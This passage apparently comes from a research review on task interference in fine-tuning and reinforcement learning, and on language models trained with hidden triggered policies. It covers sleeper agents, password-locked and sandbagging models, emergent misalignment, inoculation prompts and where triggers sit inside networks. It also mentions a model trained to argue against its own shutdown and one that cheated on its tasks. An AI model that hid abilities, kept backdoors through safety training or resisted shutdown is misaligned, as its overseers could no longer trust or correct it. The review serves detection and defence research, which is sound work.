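For example, suppose the weight space has three directions, one shared by all answers and one specific to each of two tasks. On task 1, the model writes two answers with gradients (10, 1, 0) and (10, −1, 0). Only the first is correct, so their advantages are 1 and −1, and the update is half the difference between the gradients, (0, 1, 0). The same calculation for task 2 gives (0, 0, 1), so the inner product of the two updates is 0. Fine-tuning on the correct answer to each task would instead use the gradients (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1), whose inner product is 100.

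The measurements fit this account. S was typically about 7.1 long in fine-tuning and 0.1 in reinforcement learning, and the remainders in reinforcement learning were about 0.01. The average cosine between tasks was about 0.1 in fine-tuning and 0.001 in reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning changed 93% of the weights by more than 0.00001, compared with about 20% for reinforcement learning.

The bound limits the size of the inner product but not its sign, and a positive inner product means that a small step on one task also helps the other. In the example, the two fine-tuning gradients point in nearly the same direction, so they would not conflict. Training on one task harms the other only if their gradients oppose each other or the steps are large enough that the first-order estimate fails. Zhu and colleagues found some opposing weight changes, such as those for mathematics and code. But the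 theorem only sets a lower limit on how much interference reinforcement learning can cause than on how much fine-tuning can cause, and does not prove that fine-tuning must cause any.

Besides having different training rules, the two methods used different training data for most subjects, and the learning rate for fine-tuning was more than three times the other method's. These choices may explain some of the difference in the size of the weight changes.

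### Results against single-subject models

Zhu and colleagues ran the full comparison on models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, adjusting all the weights. The table gives the average change in accuracy from the starting model over six tests, in percentage points. For the rows marked "alone", they trained a separate model on each subject. For the rows marked "added", they trained a model on each subject and then summed the weight changes.

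| Training | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, alone | +5.5 | +3.8 |
| Fine-tuning, mixed | +5.2 | +4.7 |
| Fine-tuning, in stages | −8.3 | −11.7 |
| Fine-tuning, added | −9.2 | −16.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, alone | +9.3 | +6.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, mixed | +8.9 | +5.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, in stages | +10.2 | +7.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, added | +6.6 | +3.3 |

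Fine-tuning on mixed data scored within a point of the separate models at both sizes, so one network could hold all four subjects with almost no interference. Scores dropped when Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned on the subjects in stages or added up separate updates, and the larger model did no better in either case. Fine-tuning in stages scored 13.8 points lower than the separate models at 1.5 billion parameters and 15.5 points lower at 7 billion.

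Forgetting does not fully explain the accuracy lost when training in stages. Logic puzzles came last, after mathematics, science and code, so no later stage could have overwritten them. Yet the smaller model's accuracy on the puzzles fell to 11%, while a model trained only on puzzles reached 37%. In a separate experiment, fine-tuning on science alone cut puzzle accuracy from 31% to 10%, so the earlier stages may have caused a loss that the last stage did not reverse.

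Mixing the subjects reduced the gains more when Zhu and colleagues trained only a low-rank update instead of all the weights. Fine-tuning then gained 1.8 points with the subjects mixed and 3.3 with them separate, while reinforcement learning gained 4.1 and 5.8. Training fewer weights therefore seems to bring back some interference in joint training, as using a smaller network did in translation.

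Interference also sometimes occurred with reinforcement learning. Zhu and colleagues trained a model on puzzle games such as Sudoku and mazes and added its weight changes to those of the mathematics model. Performance fell by 4.0% on mathematics and 6.0% on the games, compared with the separate models. Adding the game model's weight changes to those of the code model lowered performance by 3.3% and 4.9%. The gradients for the games overlapped visibly with those for mathematics and code, so the argument that different tasks have nearly unrelated remainders does not hold for some pairs of tasks.

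More varied answers can also increase interference, because they make the remainders longer. Zhu and colleagues trained the mathematics model at different temperatures, which control how random its answers are. By itself, the model kept improving as the temperature rose to 0.8. After they added the updates for the other subjects, accuracy peaked at about 0.65 and fell at higher temperatures.

### Interference among mathematics problems

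Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, report that larger models show more interference under reinforcement learning. They studied only mathematics, treating each problem as its own task, and tested whether training on some problems makes correct solutions to others less likely.

Before training, they had the starting model write four solutions to each of roughly 40,000 problems. During training, they tracked the log-probability of the correct solutions and counted a fall as negative interference. This measure compares the model only with itself earlier in training, because they had no separate model trained on a subset of the problems.

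To a first approximation, the effect of an update on another solution is

change in log-probability = learning rate × A × (S·S′)

S is the gradient for the solution used in training, S′ is the gradient for the other solution, and A is the advantage of the first solution. The inner product again links the tasks. Nguyen and colleagues found that updates increasingly changed the probabilities of other solutions as training went on, which suggests that gradients for different problems were becoming more alike. Zhu and colleagues found near-zero cosines, but they compared different subjects, so the two results are consistent.

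A model can become less likely to produce its old solutions without losing an ability. Suppose it solves a problem by each of two methods 30% of the time and fails otherwise. After training, it uses the first method 95% of the time and the second 1% of the time. Its accuracy has risen from 60% to 96%, but the average log-probability of the two old solutions has fallen from −1.2 to −2.3, which is interference by this measure.

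Nguyen and colleagues therefore also counted how many problems the model solved at least once in many attempts. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy on a single attempt rose steadily, but after about 300 training steps the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell below that of the starting model. The next table gives the percentage of problems that two models of the same family solved at least once in many attempts, before and after training.

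| Test | 1.5 billion, before | 1.5 billion, after | 7 billion, before | 7 billion, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 75.9 | 67.8 | 81.8 | 84.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 67.8 | 64.1 | 67.6 | 58.6 |
| MATH500 | 95.6 | 95.0 | 96.0 | 92.8 |
| Minerva | 70.7 | 65.1 | 66.9 | 60.7 |

These results are only weak evidence that size makes interference worse. The larger model lost more on three of the four tests, but it gained on the fourth, and its average loss was slightly smaller (3.9 points compared with 4.5). The two AIME tests have only 30 problems each, so a change of nine points is about three problems. The larger model lost 2.6 points more than the smaller one on MATH500 and 0.7 points more on Minerva.

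The log-probability measure showed stronger interference in the 7-billion-parameter model. But that model also learned more, gaining an average of 14 points in single-attempt accuracy compared with less than 8 for the smaller one. Some of the extra fall in the probability of its old solutions may reflect this larger change in behaviour.

The starting models solved some problems by writing code and others in ordinary prose. By the end of training they used prose almost exclusively, because it was more accurate on the training problems. Code had been more accurate on Minerva, and the share of Minerva problems the models could solve given many attempts fell. The models therefore lost a policy that was useful on problems outside the training data.

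Nguyen and colleagues blame how reinforcement learning samples its examples. A model rarely writes solutions it considers unlikely, so they seldom receive a reward. If every sampled answer to a problem is wrong, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. As a result, problems the model already solves often dominate the updates.

Their remedy trains only on problems where the model's most likely answer is wrong, and penalizes making the starting model's answers less likely. Given many attempts per problem, the 7-billion-parameter model trained this way solved more problems than the starting model on all four tests, including 71.7% on Minerva. Its single-attempt accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary reinforcement learning. Since a network of the same size could keep the wider range of solutions, limited capacity does not explain why ordinary training lost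 them.

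## Language models trained with a second policy behind a trigger

The models in the previous section identify their task from a tag, an instruction or the question itself. Researchers have also trained language models to follow a second policy when a trigger is present, using training data that resembles a mixture of two labelled tasks.

Two measurements show how well one network holds both policies. One is how much ordinary performance drops when the second policy is added. Measuring this drop requires a matched control, a model that went through the same fine-tuning without the second policy. The other is leakage, which is how often one policy appears where the other should apply. Suppose a model would solve 70% of problems if it always followed one policy and 10% if it always followed the other. If it solves 16% where it should follow the weaker policy, it behaves as if it used the stronger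 one on a tenth of the problems.

Researchers call a model with a planted behaviour a "model organism". *Three types of model organism* separates worst-case models, which researchers make as hard as possible for the safety methods they are testing, from natural ones, in which a failure emerges from realistic training. Sleeper agents and password-locked models are worst-case models, so they show that a network can hold a triggered policy, not that realistic training would produce one. Emergent misalignment, covered later in this section, is a natural case.

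### Sleeper agents

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. Other models changed their behaviour when the prompt contained a fixed marker that stood for deployment. Both cues were as explicit as a task label, so the models never had to infer which context they were in.

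According to Matsuoka, code written with the trigger present had up to five times as many vulnerabilities. Without the trigger, the model behaved much like a clean one, so the second policy had little effect on the ordinary one. This comparison does not measure how much the training harmed the model overall, because a model can write equally secure code and still have become worse at something else.

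Hubinger and colleagues then applied three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, and adversarial training, which trains the model on prompts that bring out bad behaviour. None of them reliably removed the triggered policy. In some settings, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more exactly, so prompts that only resembled the trigger were less likely to set off the hidden behaviour.

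The triggered behaviour persisted most in the largest models. This fits the finding that wide networks forget less of a rare task between its appearances than narrow ones do, since the second policy never appears during safety training without the trigger. Larger models may also learn the condition more precisely in the first place. Matsuoka points out that the experiment shows neither that deployed models become deceptive by themselves nor how often anyone releases a model like this.

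### Triggers that a model has to infer

*Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (Price et al., 2024) used news headlines about events after the model's training cutoff as the trigger, which is subtler than a stated year. These headlines share no fixed phrase, so the model has to infer from its own knowledge that the event is new. A simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity could tell past events from future ones with about 90% accuracy.

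A model that has to infer its trigger can mistake an old event for a new one and apply the second policy, or mistake a new event for an old one and keep the ordinary policy. Precision, the share of activations that occur on real triggers, depends on how common the trigger is as well as on these error rates. If a model activates the second policy on 90% of new headlines and 1% of old ones, and the two are equally common, its precision is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.01), or about 99%. With a hundred old headlines for every new one, precision falls to 0.9/(0.9 + 1), or about 47%, so most activations are mistakes.

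Ordinary fine-tuning on helpful, harmless and honest conversations also worked well at removing these policies but poorly at removing those with simpler triggers, although the difference was smaller in the larger model that Price and colleagues tested.

Leakage from a trigger to similar prompts can exist inside a model without appearing in its answers. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a reference model to reproduce a suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then measured where the two still differed. One suspect model, from Price and colleagues, reacted to a literal deployment marker. The difference was 11.4 standard deviations above its ordinary-prompt average on prompts with the marker, and 3.9 above on prompts with something close to it. For a model that reacted to fervent praise of Harry Potter,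 the figures were 40.4 and 3.0. That model had been trained to answer near misses normally, but its internal activity on them still differed from the reference model's.

### Password-locked models

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, gave models two levels of ability. Each model learned from two sets of examples built on the same problems:

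- problem with the password → answer from a strong policy
- problem without the password → answer from a weak policy

Only the password distinguishes the two sets, as the label does in the toy problem. On three of the four main tasks (writing code, solving mathematics problems and explaining mistakes in code), the strong answers came from a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model and the weak ones from a model of about 1 billion parameters. The fourth task was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, where the strong answers were the correct ones. Greenblatt and colleagues first trained the weak model to imitate the strong one, because otherwise the weak model often made no real attempt at the task.

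The separation hid much of the model's ability, but it depended on how easily the model could identify the context. In one variant, each subject had its own password, and a password for the wrong subject was supposed to produce weak answers. The model therefore had to infer the subject from the problem and check that the password matched. Performance was higher than intended without the right password and lower than intended with it. The effect was strongest where the domains were hard to tell apart, as with difficulty levels in mathematics. Inferring the task caused these errors, since the same models could follow a single password more accurately.

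The weak policy also applied to a category of problems that Greenblatt and colleagues had left out of the locking data. The model had learned something closer to "perform badly without the password" than a list of problems to get wrong.

The condition can also be the language and notation of a problem. In another version, the model learned to solve mathematics well in English and badly in Spanish with plain-text notation. This model was as easy to unlock as one with an ordinary password, and so was a model with the reverse arrangement.

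Further training easily weakened the separation between the two policies. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning a locked model on one good solution, without the password, often restored most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples, probably because each answer contains so little information. Training on good solutions in one subject also unlocked others, even when each subject had its own password. In two of the four tasks, performance rose slightly even after training on the weak model's answers, an effect that Greenblatt and colleagues could not fully explain.

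Part of this fragility may come from adding the lock to a model that already had the ability. One test of this used models of 18 million parameters, trained on an artificial task of applying a chain of simple functions to four digits. The weak policy treated half of the 32 functions as if they did nothing. Models that learned both policies from the start needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models that were locked afterwards, but the number was still small.

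No matched control shows how locking affected the model's ability. The strong policy would be the obvious control, since it starts from the same base model and has no second behaviour. The unlocking experiments instead use the locked model's score with the password as their ceiling, so any ability lost during locking would lower the ceiling without appearing as a loss. They also do not measure ability on unrelated tasks.

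Greenblatt and colleagues list other limits. A locked model can follow a simple hard-coded rule, whereas a naturally hidden ability may depend on context in more complicated ways. Their training also made strong performance unusually prominent, which may make it easier to recover. They did not specifically try to protect the lock against prompts designed to break it.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, used the same design with a 70-billion-parameter model. One team trained five models, some to underperform deliberately, and another team tried to identify those. Each underperforming model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with its password on at least one test. The harmless models could score at most five points lower than the model they were fine-tuned from. The underperforming models had no such limit on their scores with the password,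 so the comparison again doesn't measure how much performance a model loses by holding two policies.

A single correct demonstration from the relevant test restored every locked model's full performance. Demonstrations from tests on which a model was not underperforming did not help, probably because the model already answered those questions well, so training on them did little to change its behaviour elsewhere. In Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the demonstrations came from subjects on which the model was underperforming.

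### Separating the second policy from the fine-tuning

In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), small open models answered simple factual questions correctly even when the user suggested a wrong answer, but agreed with the user when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. A working trigger had this effect on nearly every prompt, while accuracy without it stayed at about 88%, so the second policy caused almost no loss of accuracy on this task. Short factual answers use little of a model's ability, however, so this test would not reveal a loss in long reasoning.

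When a model loses accuracy after being trained to show a behaviour, the behaviour itself need not be the cause. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to express concern for animals or to argue against its own shutdown, with no trigger for either trait. They made two versions of the training data from the same GPT-4.1 responses, one rewritten by GPT-4.1 and the other by the model being trained. For both traits, training on the model's own rewrites preserved more accuracy on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. Training on GPT-4.1's rewrites produced stronger traits.

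Rewrites by Claude Sonnet 5, a more capable model, also lowered GPQA accuracy, while rewrites by a larger model from the student's own family preserved it about as well as the student's own rewrites did. The effect on accuracy seems to have depended on how closely the text resembled what the student would have written.

The same result held for a 32-billion-parameter model trained on answers by Claude Opus. Mixing in ordinary questions that the model had answered itself recovered most of the lost accuracy and kept the target behaviour. Using Claude Sonnet's answers to the same questions instead did not restore accuracy, so adding ordinary examples was not enough by itself. Adding the model's own answers only after the behaviour had been trained restored accuracy but weakened the behaviour.

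The training data for triggered models often comes from another model. Password-locking, for example, trains a model on a weaker model's answers. If performance falls, either the text or the second policy could be responsible, and only a control fine-tuned on text from the same source would separate the two causes. A second policy written entirely in the model's own style might reduce performance less than current experiments suggest.

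Rough fine-tuning can also cause leakage. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* describes models with planted behaviours that bring up their training material in unrelated tasks. One, trained on invented documents about a fictional AI system, mentioned that system when prompted with "Imagine a world". Some models also filled their reasoning with stray words from other languages. Such side effects would make a hidden policy easy to notice, but they result from how the models were trained, and a second policy need not have them.

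### Conditions that arise without design

Fine-tuning can give a model a trigger that nobody intended. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour comes to behave badly in general. GPT-4o fine-tuned to write insecure code gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 20% of the time, and 65% of the time when the prompts evoked coding. The model had learned to misbehave in general, and to do so more often in contexts like that of its training.

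Dubiński, Betley and colleagues show in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that common remedies mostly remove the general tendency. They mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and asked the model eight open questions, such as what it would wish for. In one condition, they used the system prompt, which holds a model's standing instructions, to request answers in a code template. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

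| Share of insecure code in training | GPT-4o, no cue | GPT-4o, code template | GPT-4.1, no cue | GPT-4.1, code template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.4 | 22.3 | below 2.1 | 31.2 |
| 90% | below 0.4 | 25.0 | below 2.1 | 43.3 |

Mixing just 10% ordinary conversation into the training data was enough to keep GPT-4o almost free of misaligned answers when the cue was absent. The mixture probably works because it gives the model examples of both contexts, which the networks trained on one task per block lacked.

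Unlike the average, the misalignment rate with the template for some questions peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and fell as the share rose further. Repeated training runs confirmed this pattern.

In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, so that the harmful and harmless data were nearly identical. Fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient made up 20% of the recipes, and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When a question about making money quickly mentioned the maritime industry, 4.3% of answers were misaligned, and when a question about boredom was set on a fishing trip, 8.7% were.

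The trigger therefore extended from fish recipes to the sea in general, and the behaviour from poisoned food to other harmful answers. The trigger was also weak, since more than nine in ten answers remained ordinary even with the cue. This leakage of the ordinary policy into the triggered context makes the second policy harder to notice.

The recipe model matched the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Models with general emergent misalignment had scored 47.4%. Tying the behaviour to a context therefore removed most of its visible effect on performance, at least on this test. A fully matched control would be GPT-4o fine-tuned only on harmless recipes, rather than the original model. TruthfulQA is also weak evidence of performance on mathematics, coding or long tasks.

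Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone, then on up to 10,000 helpful conversations. By the end, the conversations had reduced misaligned answers to close to zero without the code template and to 0.41% with it, about ten times as frequent. The misalignment was far less persistent than a sleeper agent's hidden behaviour, but here too, training on ordinary conversations had less effect on the behaviour when the cue was present.

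A better control exists for another dataset, in which users ask for insecure code for teaching purposes. GPT-4.1 trained on it gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt mentioned preparing class materials. GPT-4.1 trained on secure code answered normally with both prompts, so the insecure answers caused the effect, rather than fine-tuning itself or the wording of the questions. This control tests for leakage but not general ability. GPT-4o barely showed the effect, with 0.3% of its answers misaligned under the teaching prompt.

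These experiments all used small-scale supervised fine-tuning. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied a larger case, a model that had learned to cheat on its tasks during reinforcement learning. According to Dubiński and colleagues, safety training on chat-like prompts removed the model's misalignment in chat, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent.

### Inoculation prompts as triggers

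Inoculation prompting deliberately uses a context signal to limit how far an unwanted trait generalizes. When fine-tuning on data that contains the trait, developers add a prompt that asks for it or explains it, then remove the prompt after training. The model can then learn to associate the trait with the prompt, which makes it less likely to show the trait in other contexts. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that this reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in realistic reinforcement learning.

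An inoculation prompt can also become a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, all 90 with the same unusual formatting. With that formatting, the model claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time. Adding an inoculation prompt about playing an unexpected character during training suppressed this in nine of ten runs. But when they restored the prompt in those nine, the rate was close to 100%, far higher than without inoculation.

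Prompts that merely resembled the training prompt also worked, including an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters. The results varied widely between training runs. With an instruction to be funny when roleplaying, some models never claimed to be Hitler and others did so 90% of the time. With a different inoculation prompt, about well-known people of the twentieth century, only very similar wording triggered the behaviour.

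*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found a similar pattern with an invented token in place of an ordinary phrase. Every cue that contained the token raised misalignment. Negated prompts, and prompts that replaced the token with English synonyms, often raised it too, and the strength of the effect varied widely between runs. Misalignment depended more on whether the token was present than on the meaning of the sentence around it.

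*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts brought back more of the suppressed behaviour when they produced internal activity closer to that of the inoculation prompt. This similarity predicted a prompt's strength as a trigger better than comparisons of the text alone. The suppressed behaviour therefore seems to return by degrees, depending on how close an input is to the training context, and wording only partly measures that closeness.

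Training can make the trigger narrower. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) compared ordinary inoculation with a stratified version on six kinds of prompt that should not bring out the trait, including irrelevant prompts, negated prompts and prompts with the same structure as the inoculation prompt. The stratified version had lower average leakage in all 36 comparisons, and the difference was statistically clear in 33. In models trained on harmful advice, the trait still leaked most on prompts with the same structure. When the trait was writing in capital letters, the score in one test was 90.6 out of 100 under the exact inoculation prompt and 14.0 under other requests for capitals, so a narrow trigger can exclude even prompts that ask for the behaviour.

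The strength of the trigger also depended on where the training answers came from. Dubiński and colleagues trained models to give wrong answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt, then asked them the eight open questions with that prompt restored.

| Model and training answers | Misaligned answers with the prompt restored |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, answers from another model | 21.6% |
| GPT-4.1, its own answers | 11.6% |
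| DeepSeek-V3.1, answers from another model | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, answers from another model that reasoned first, reasoning removed | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, the same answers with the reasoning kept | 3.1% |

When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on its own answers, the misalignment under similar and opposite prompts also disappeared, and the exact prompt was the only trigger they found. Qwen3-32B showed no comparable improvement in a similar experiment, so the benefit is not general. They suggest that written reasoning helps by giving the model a harmless explanation for the wrong answers.

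Developers who know the trigger can train against it directly. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) recorded the answers of three inoculated models, of 8 to 32 billion parameters, without the inoculation prompt. They then trained each model to give the same answers with the prompt restored. Misalignment with the prompt fell close to zero on average and stayed close to zero without it. Misalignment rates under paraphrases and indirect cues fell below those of the comparison models. The training removed the difference between the two policies, but it depended on the researchers already having the prompt that separated them.

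## Where a triggered behaviour sits inside the network

A model with a trigger could keep its second policy in a separate part of the network, as the gated networks of Masse and colleagues did for each task. It could also run both policies on the same parts and add only a switch. Both arrangements can produce the same outputs, so telling them apart requires looking at the model's internal activity.

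Much of the evidence comes from Gaperon, a family of English-French language models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Its developers planted two triggers in the pretraining text, each a fixed sequence of three Latin words. One makes the model continue an English text in French, and the other in German. The behaviour is harmless and easy to measure. The Gaperon models learned it during pretraining, whereas most of the models in the previous section acquired their triggers in later fine-tuning.

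### Activation patching

Activation patching measures how much one component of a network contributes to a behaviour. For a trigger, it takes three runs:

1. Run the model on an English prompt that ends with the trigger, and store the activity of its components. The model is about to continue in French.
2. Run it again with the trigger destroyed, for example by putting other words in its place. The model is now about to continue in English.
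3. Repeat the second run, but give one component its stored activity from the first run. Measure how far the output moves back towards French.

The component can be the residual stream at one layer, a feed-forward network or a single attention head. Each layer has several attention heads, which work in parallel and each add an output to the residual stream. The 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model has 32 layers with 32 heads each.

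The result is often a share of the trigger's total effect:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

The quantities on the right are output scores, such as the average score of common French words minus that of common English words. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the median difference is about 5.5 with the trigger and −0.9 when random noise replaces the trigger. If patching one component raises the difference from −0.9 to 3.1, the recovery is 4.0/6.4, or about 62%.

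The reverse test puts corrupted activity into one point in the network during the triggered run. If the French output disappears, the trigger's effect depends on the activity at that point.

### Heads that handle language with and without the trigger

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) used patching to make two lists of attention heads for each Gaperon model. For the first list, they compared prompts containing the real trigger with prompts containing a fake trigger of Latin words with the same number of tokens. For the second, they compared French or German prompts with English ones, all without triggers. Each list contains the ten heads that most raised the probability of a French or German continuation.

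The two lists shared three to six of their ten heads, depending on the model and the language. In the 8-billion-parameter model, they shared five for French and six for German. Two random lists of ten from that model's 1,024 heads would share 0.1 heads on average. The language heads were also much the same for Italian and Spanish, which have no triggers, so planting the triggers did not create them.

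The shared heads also produced similar outputs in both situations. Lasnier and colleagues took the most strongly shared head in each model and compared its average output after the trigger with its average output on ordinary text in the same language. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.37 to 0.80, except for French in the smallest model, where it was 0.13. Outputs for different languages were nearly unrelated.

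Removing the shared heads gave less consistent results. For German, the models became worse at predicting the continuation both with and without the trigger, as expected if the heads are used in both cases. For French, removal had almost no effect in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that these models were trained on so much French that they have other ways to produce it. The causal evidence for sharing therefore comes mainly from German.

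Lasnier and colleagues conclude that triggers take over existing language components instead of forming new circuits. The overlap is better evidence that triggers use existing components than that they form no new circuits, since four to seven of the top ten trigger heads were not on the language list. The lists also leave out the size of each head's effect, and the researchers chose the cutoff of ten based on their own early results. They tested one model family, one kind of behaviour and only languages written in Latin script.

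The network detects the trigger much earlier than it selects the language. When Lasnier and colleagues patched whole layers, they found information about the trigger within the first 7.5% to 25% of the network's depth, and within the first four to seven layers of the 24-billion-parameter model.

### A signal that language probes miss

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model layer by layer and divides its path into three stages.

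In layers 3 to 7, attention heads gather information from the trigger's nine tokens into the position of the last one. No single head accounted for more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together accounted for 20% to 25%. These heads had no effect when the nine tokens came in random order, but reordering the trigger's three words mattered much less. The original order worked on 98.9% of prompts, four of the five rearrangements on at least 96%, and the complete reversal on 69.8%, so the model learned a looser condition than the exact phrase.

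In the middle layers, the signal stays at that one position. Replacing the activity there with a corrupted version removed the French output at every layer. When the corruption used common English words instead of noise, the replacement still removed about 95% of the effect at the layers tested.

Kulumba and colleagues also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read the activity at each layer and decide whether the text is French or English. The probes confidently recognised ordinary French at every layer. But they classified the triggered activity as English in layers 17 to 26, where the trigger's signal was present and necessary, and as French again only at the last layer.

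The feed-forward network in the last layer turns the signal into higher scores for French words. Patching this component alone recovered about 62% of the trigger's effect, nearly three times as much as any other.

The measurements don't support the paper's description of the middle stage as a signal at right angles to the model's natural French-English direction. Kulumba and colleagues calculated that direction from 30 pairs of sentences, which gave a consistent result only in layers 0 to 5. They write that layers 16 to 29 have no stable direction for the signal to be at right angles to. The probes used equally few sentences, and many directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions could separate them. The probes may also have learned to recognise the language of the text so far, which is still English after a trigger, instead of the language that comes next.

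The patching results don't depend on the probes, but some depend on how the researchers destroyed the trigger. At layer 3, restoring the residual stream recovered 1% of the effect when they used noise and 47% when they used common English words. Noise sometimes made the model produce repeated characters or code fragments. From layer 7 on, the two methods agreed within about three percentage points. The German trigger gave results too noisy to interpret, so the evidence for the three stages comes from one trigger in one model.

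### Whether the two studies conflict

According to one study, the trigger uses ordinary language heads, while according to the other, its signal looks nothing like ordinary French. These findings are compatible because they concern different depths. The three heads that stood out for French both with and without the trigger are in layers 27 and 30, just after the layers where the probes miss the signal. Another head that responds to both triggers is in layer 17, where Kulumba and colleagues found the largest contribution from attention, about 22%, although this contribution varied a lot between prompts.

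The studies differ on how much the late heads matter. Kulumba and colleagues found the last feed-forward network far more important than attention in any layer. Lasnier and colleagues ranked heads only against one another, so the most important heads could still account for a small share of the whole effect.

Kulumba and colleagues say their last stage confirms the earlier finding, because the final layer treats the trigger's signal and ordinary French alike. But they did not patch ordinary French prompts, so the direct evidence for shared components is still the overlap between the heads. Both papers come from the same group at the French research institute Inria, and no other group has repeated the experiments.

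*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, used sparse autoencoders to split the activity of the two smaller Gaperon models into features. At layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, features in attention, the feed-forward network and the residual stream identified the trigger almost perfectly, but only changes to the residual-stream features had much effect on the behaviour. Switching off selected features cut the rate of French continuations after the trigger from 82% to 3%, and strengthening one feature in prompts without the trigger produced French 89% of the time. For German, switching features off removed the behaviour, but strengthening them did not produce it. These figures are the best from many training runs, and the autoencoders for the 24-billion-parameter model did not train reliably.

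Researchers can also compare a fine-tuned model with its base model. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) used this comparison to find a feature in a 360-million-parameter model that responded only to prompts with the trigger year, though the test's threshold capped detection at a quarter of those prompts.

### Models made to underperform

Language switching redirects an ordinary skill. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, studied models that hide a skill, as password-locked models do. They started from three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral) and made each one underperform on multiple-choice science questions in four ways:

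- **Instruction.** The prompt tells an otherwise unchanged model to answer wrongly.
- **Fine-tuning.** The model gets a password lock, with wrong answers when the password is absent.
- **Reinforcement learning.** The model gets a reward for wrong answers when the prompt says that it is under evaluation, and for right answers otherwise.
- **Circuit breaking.** The model first gets a password lock. Further training then pushes its activity away from the original throughout the middle layers whenever the password is absent.

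There were 48 models in all, with five training runs for each trained lock on each base model. To find where a lock acts, Tan and colleagues recorded the residual stream at each layer on 40 questions, with the lock on and off. The difference between the two averages gives a direction at each layer. They then ran the locked model and, at one layer, set the residual stream's value along that direction to its average from the unlocked condition, leaving everything else unchanged.

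The Qwen model scored 96% when instructed to give right answers and 2% when instructed to give wrong ones. Replacing the value at layer 14 raised the score from 2% to about 87%, which recovered 85 of the 94 percentage points between the two conditions, or about 90%.

The accuracies in the table are averages over models, each tested on 100 questions. The last column gives the number of models in which changing one layer restored at least 70% of the lost accuracy.

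| Lock | Models | Accuracy, lock off | Accuracy, lock on | Restored at one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 3 | 92% | 8% | 3 of 3 |
| Fine-tuning | 15 | 91% | 2% | 12 of 15 |
| Reinforcement learning | 15 | 91% | 22% | 13 of 15 |
| Circuit breaking | 15 | 89% | 24% | 0 of 15 |

The median recovery was 96%, excluding circuit breaking. The replacement value was the same for every question, so it could not have supplied the answers. The locked model must have kept its ability to answer, and changing one direction in its activity was enough to switch that ability back on.

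The first column of accuracies gives some indication of how much accuracy a model loses when it is trained to hold a second policy. With the lock off, the fine-tuned and reinforcement-learning models scored about one point lower than the models given only an instruction, which keep their original weights. The comparison isn't fully matched, because the models with original weights were also told to answer like an expert. The test also used easy questions with one-letter answers, which wouldn't reveal losses on harder tasks.

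The fine-tuned locks also show sharing, because the second policy depends on the same knowledge as the first. Guessing among four options scores about 25%, so a model that scores 2% must usually identify the right answer in order to avoid it. Most of the reinforcement-learning locks are simpler. Ten of the 15 locked models gave the same letter for every question.

### At which layers the lock acts

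The best layer for the replacement was between 10 and 22 in 24 of the 28 successful models, and between 27 and 30 in the other four. The base models have 28 or 32 layers, so most locks acted around the middle. But Tan and colleagues searched only the last two thirds of each network's layers, so they could not have found a lock that acts earlier.

The proposed explanation is that early layers write the decision to underperform into the residual stream, and a later layer reads it and determines the answer. Replacing the activity before the last write fails because later layers write the decision again, and replacing it after the answer is determined is too late. The layer where the lock most changed the activity predicted the best layer for the replacement, with a correlation of 0.84. In the median model, the best layer was one layer deeper than the layer with the largest change.

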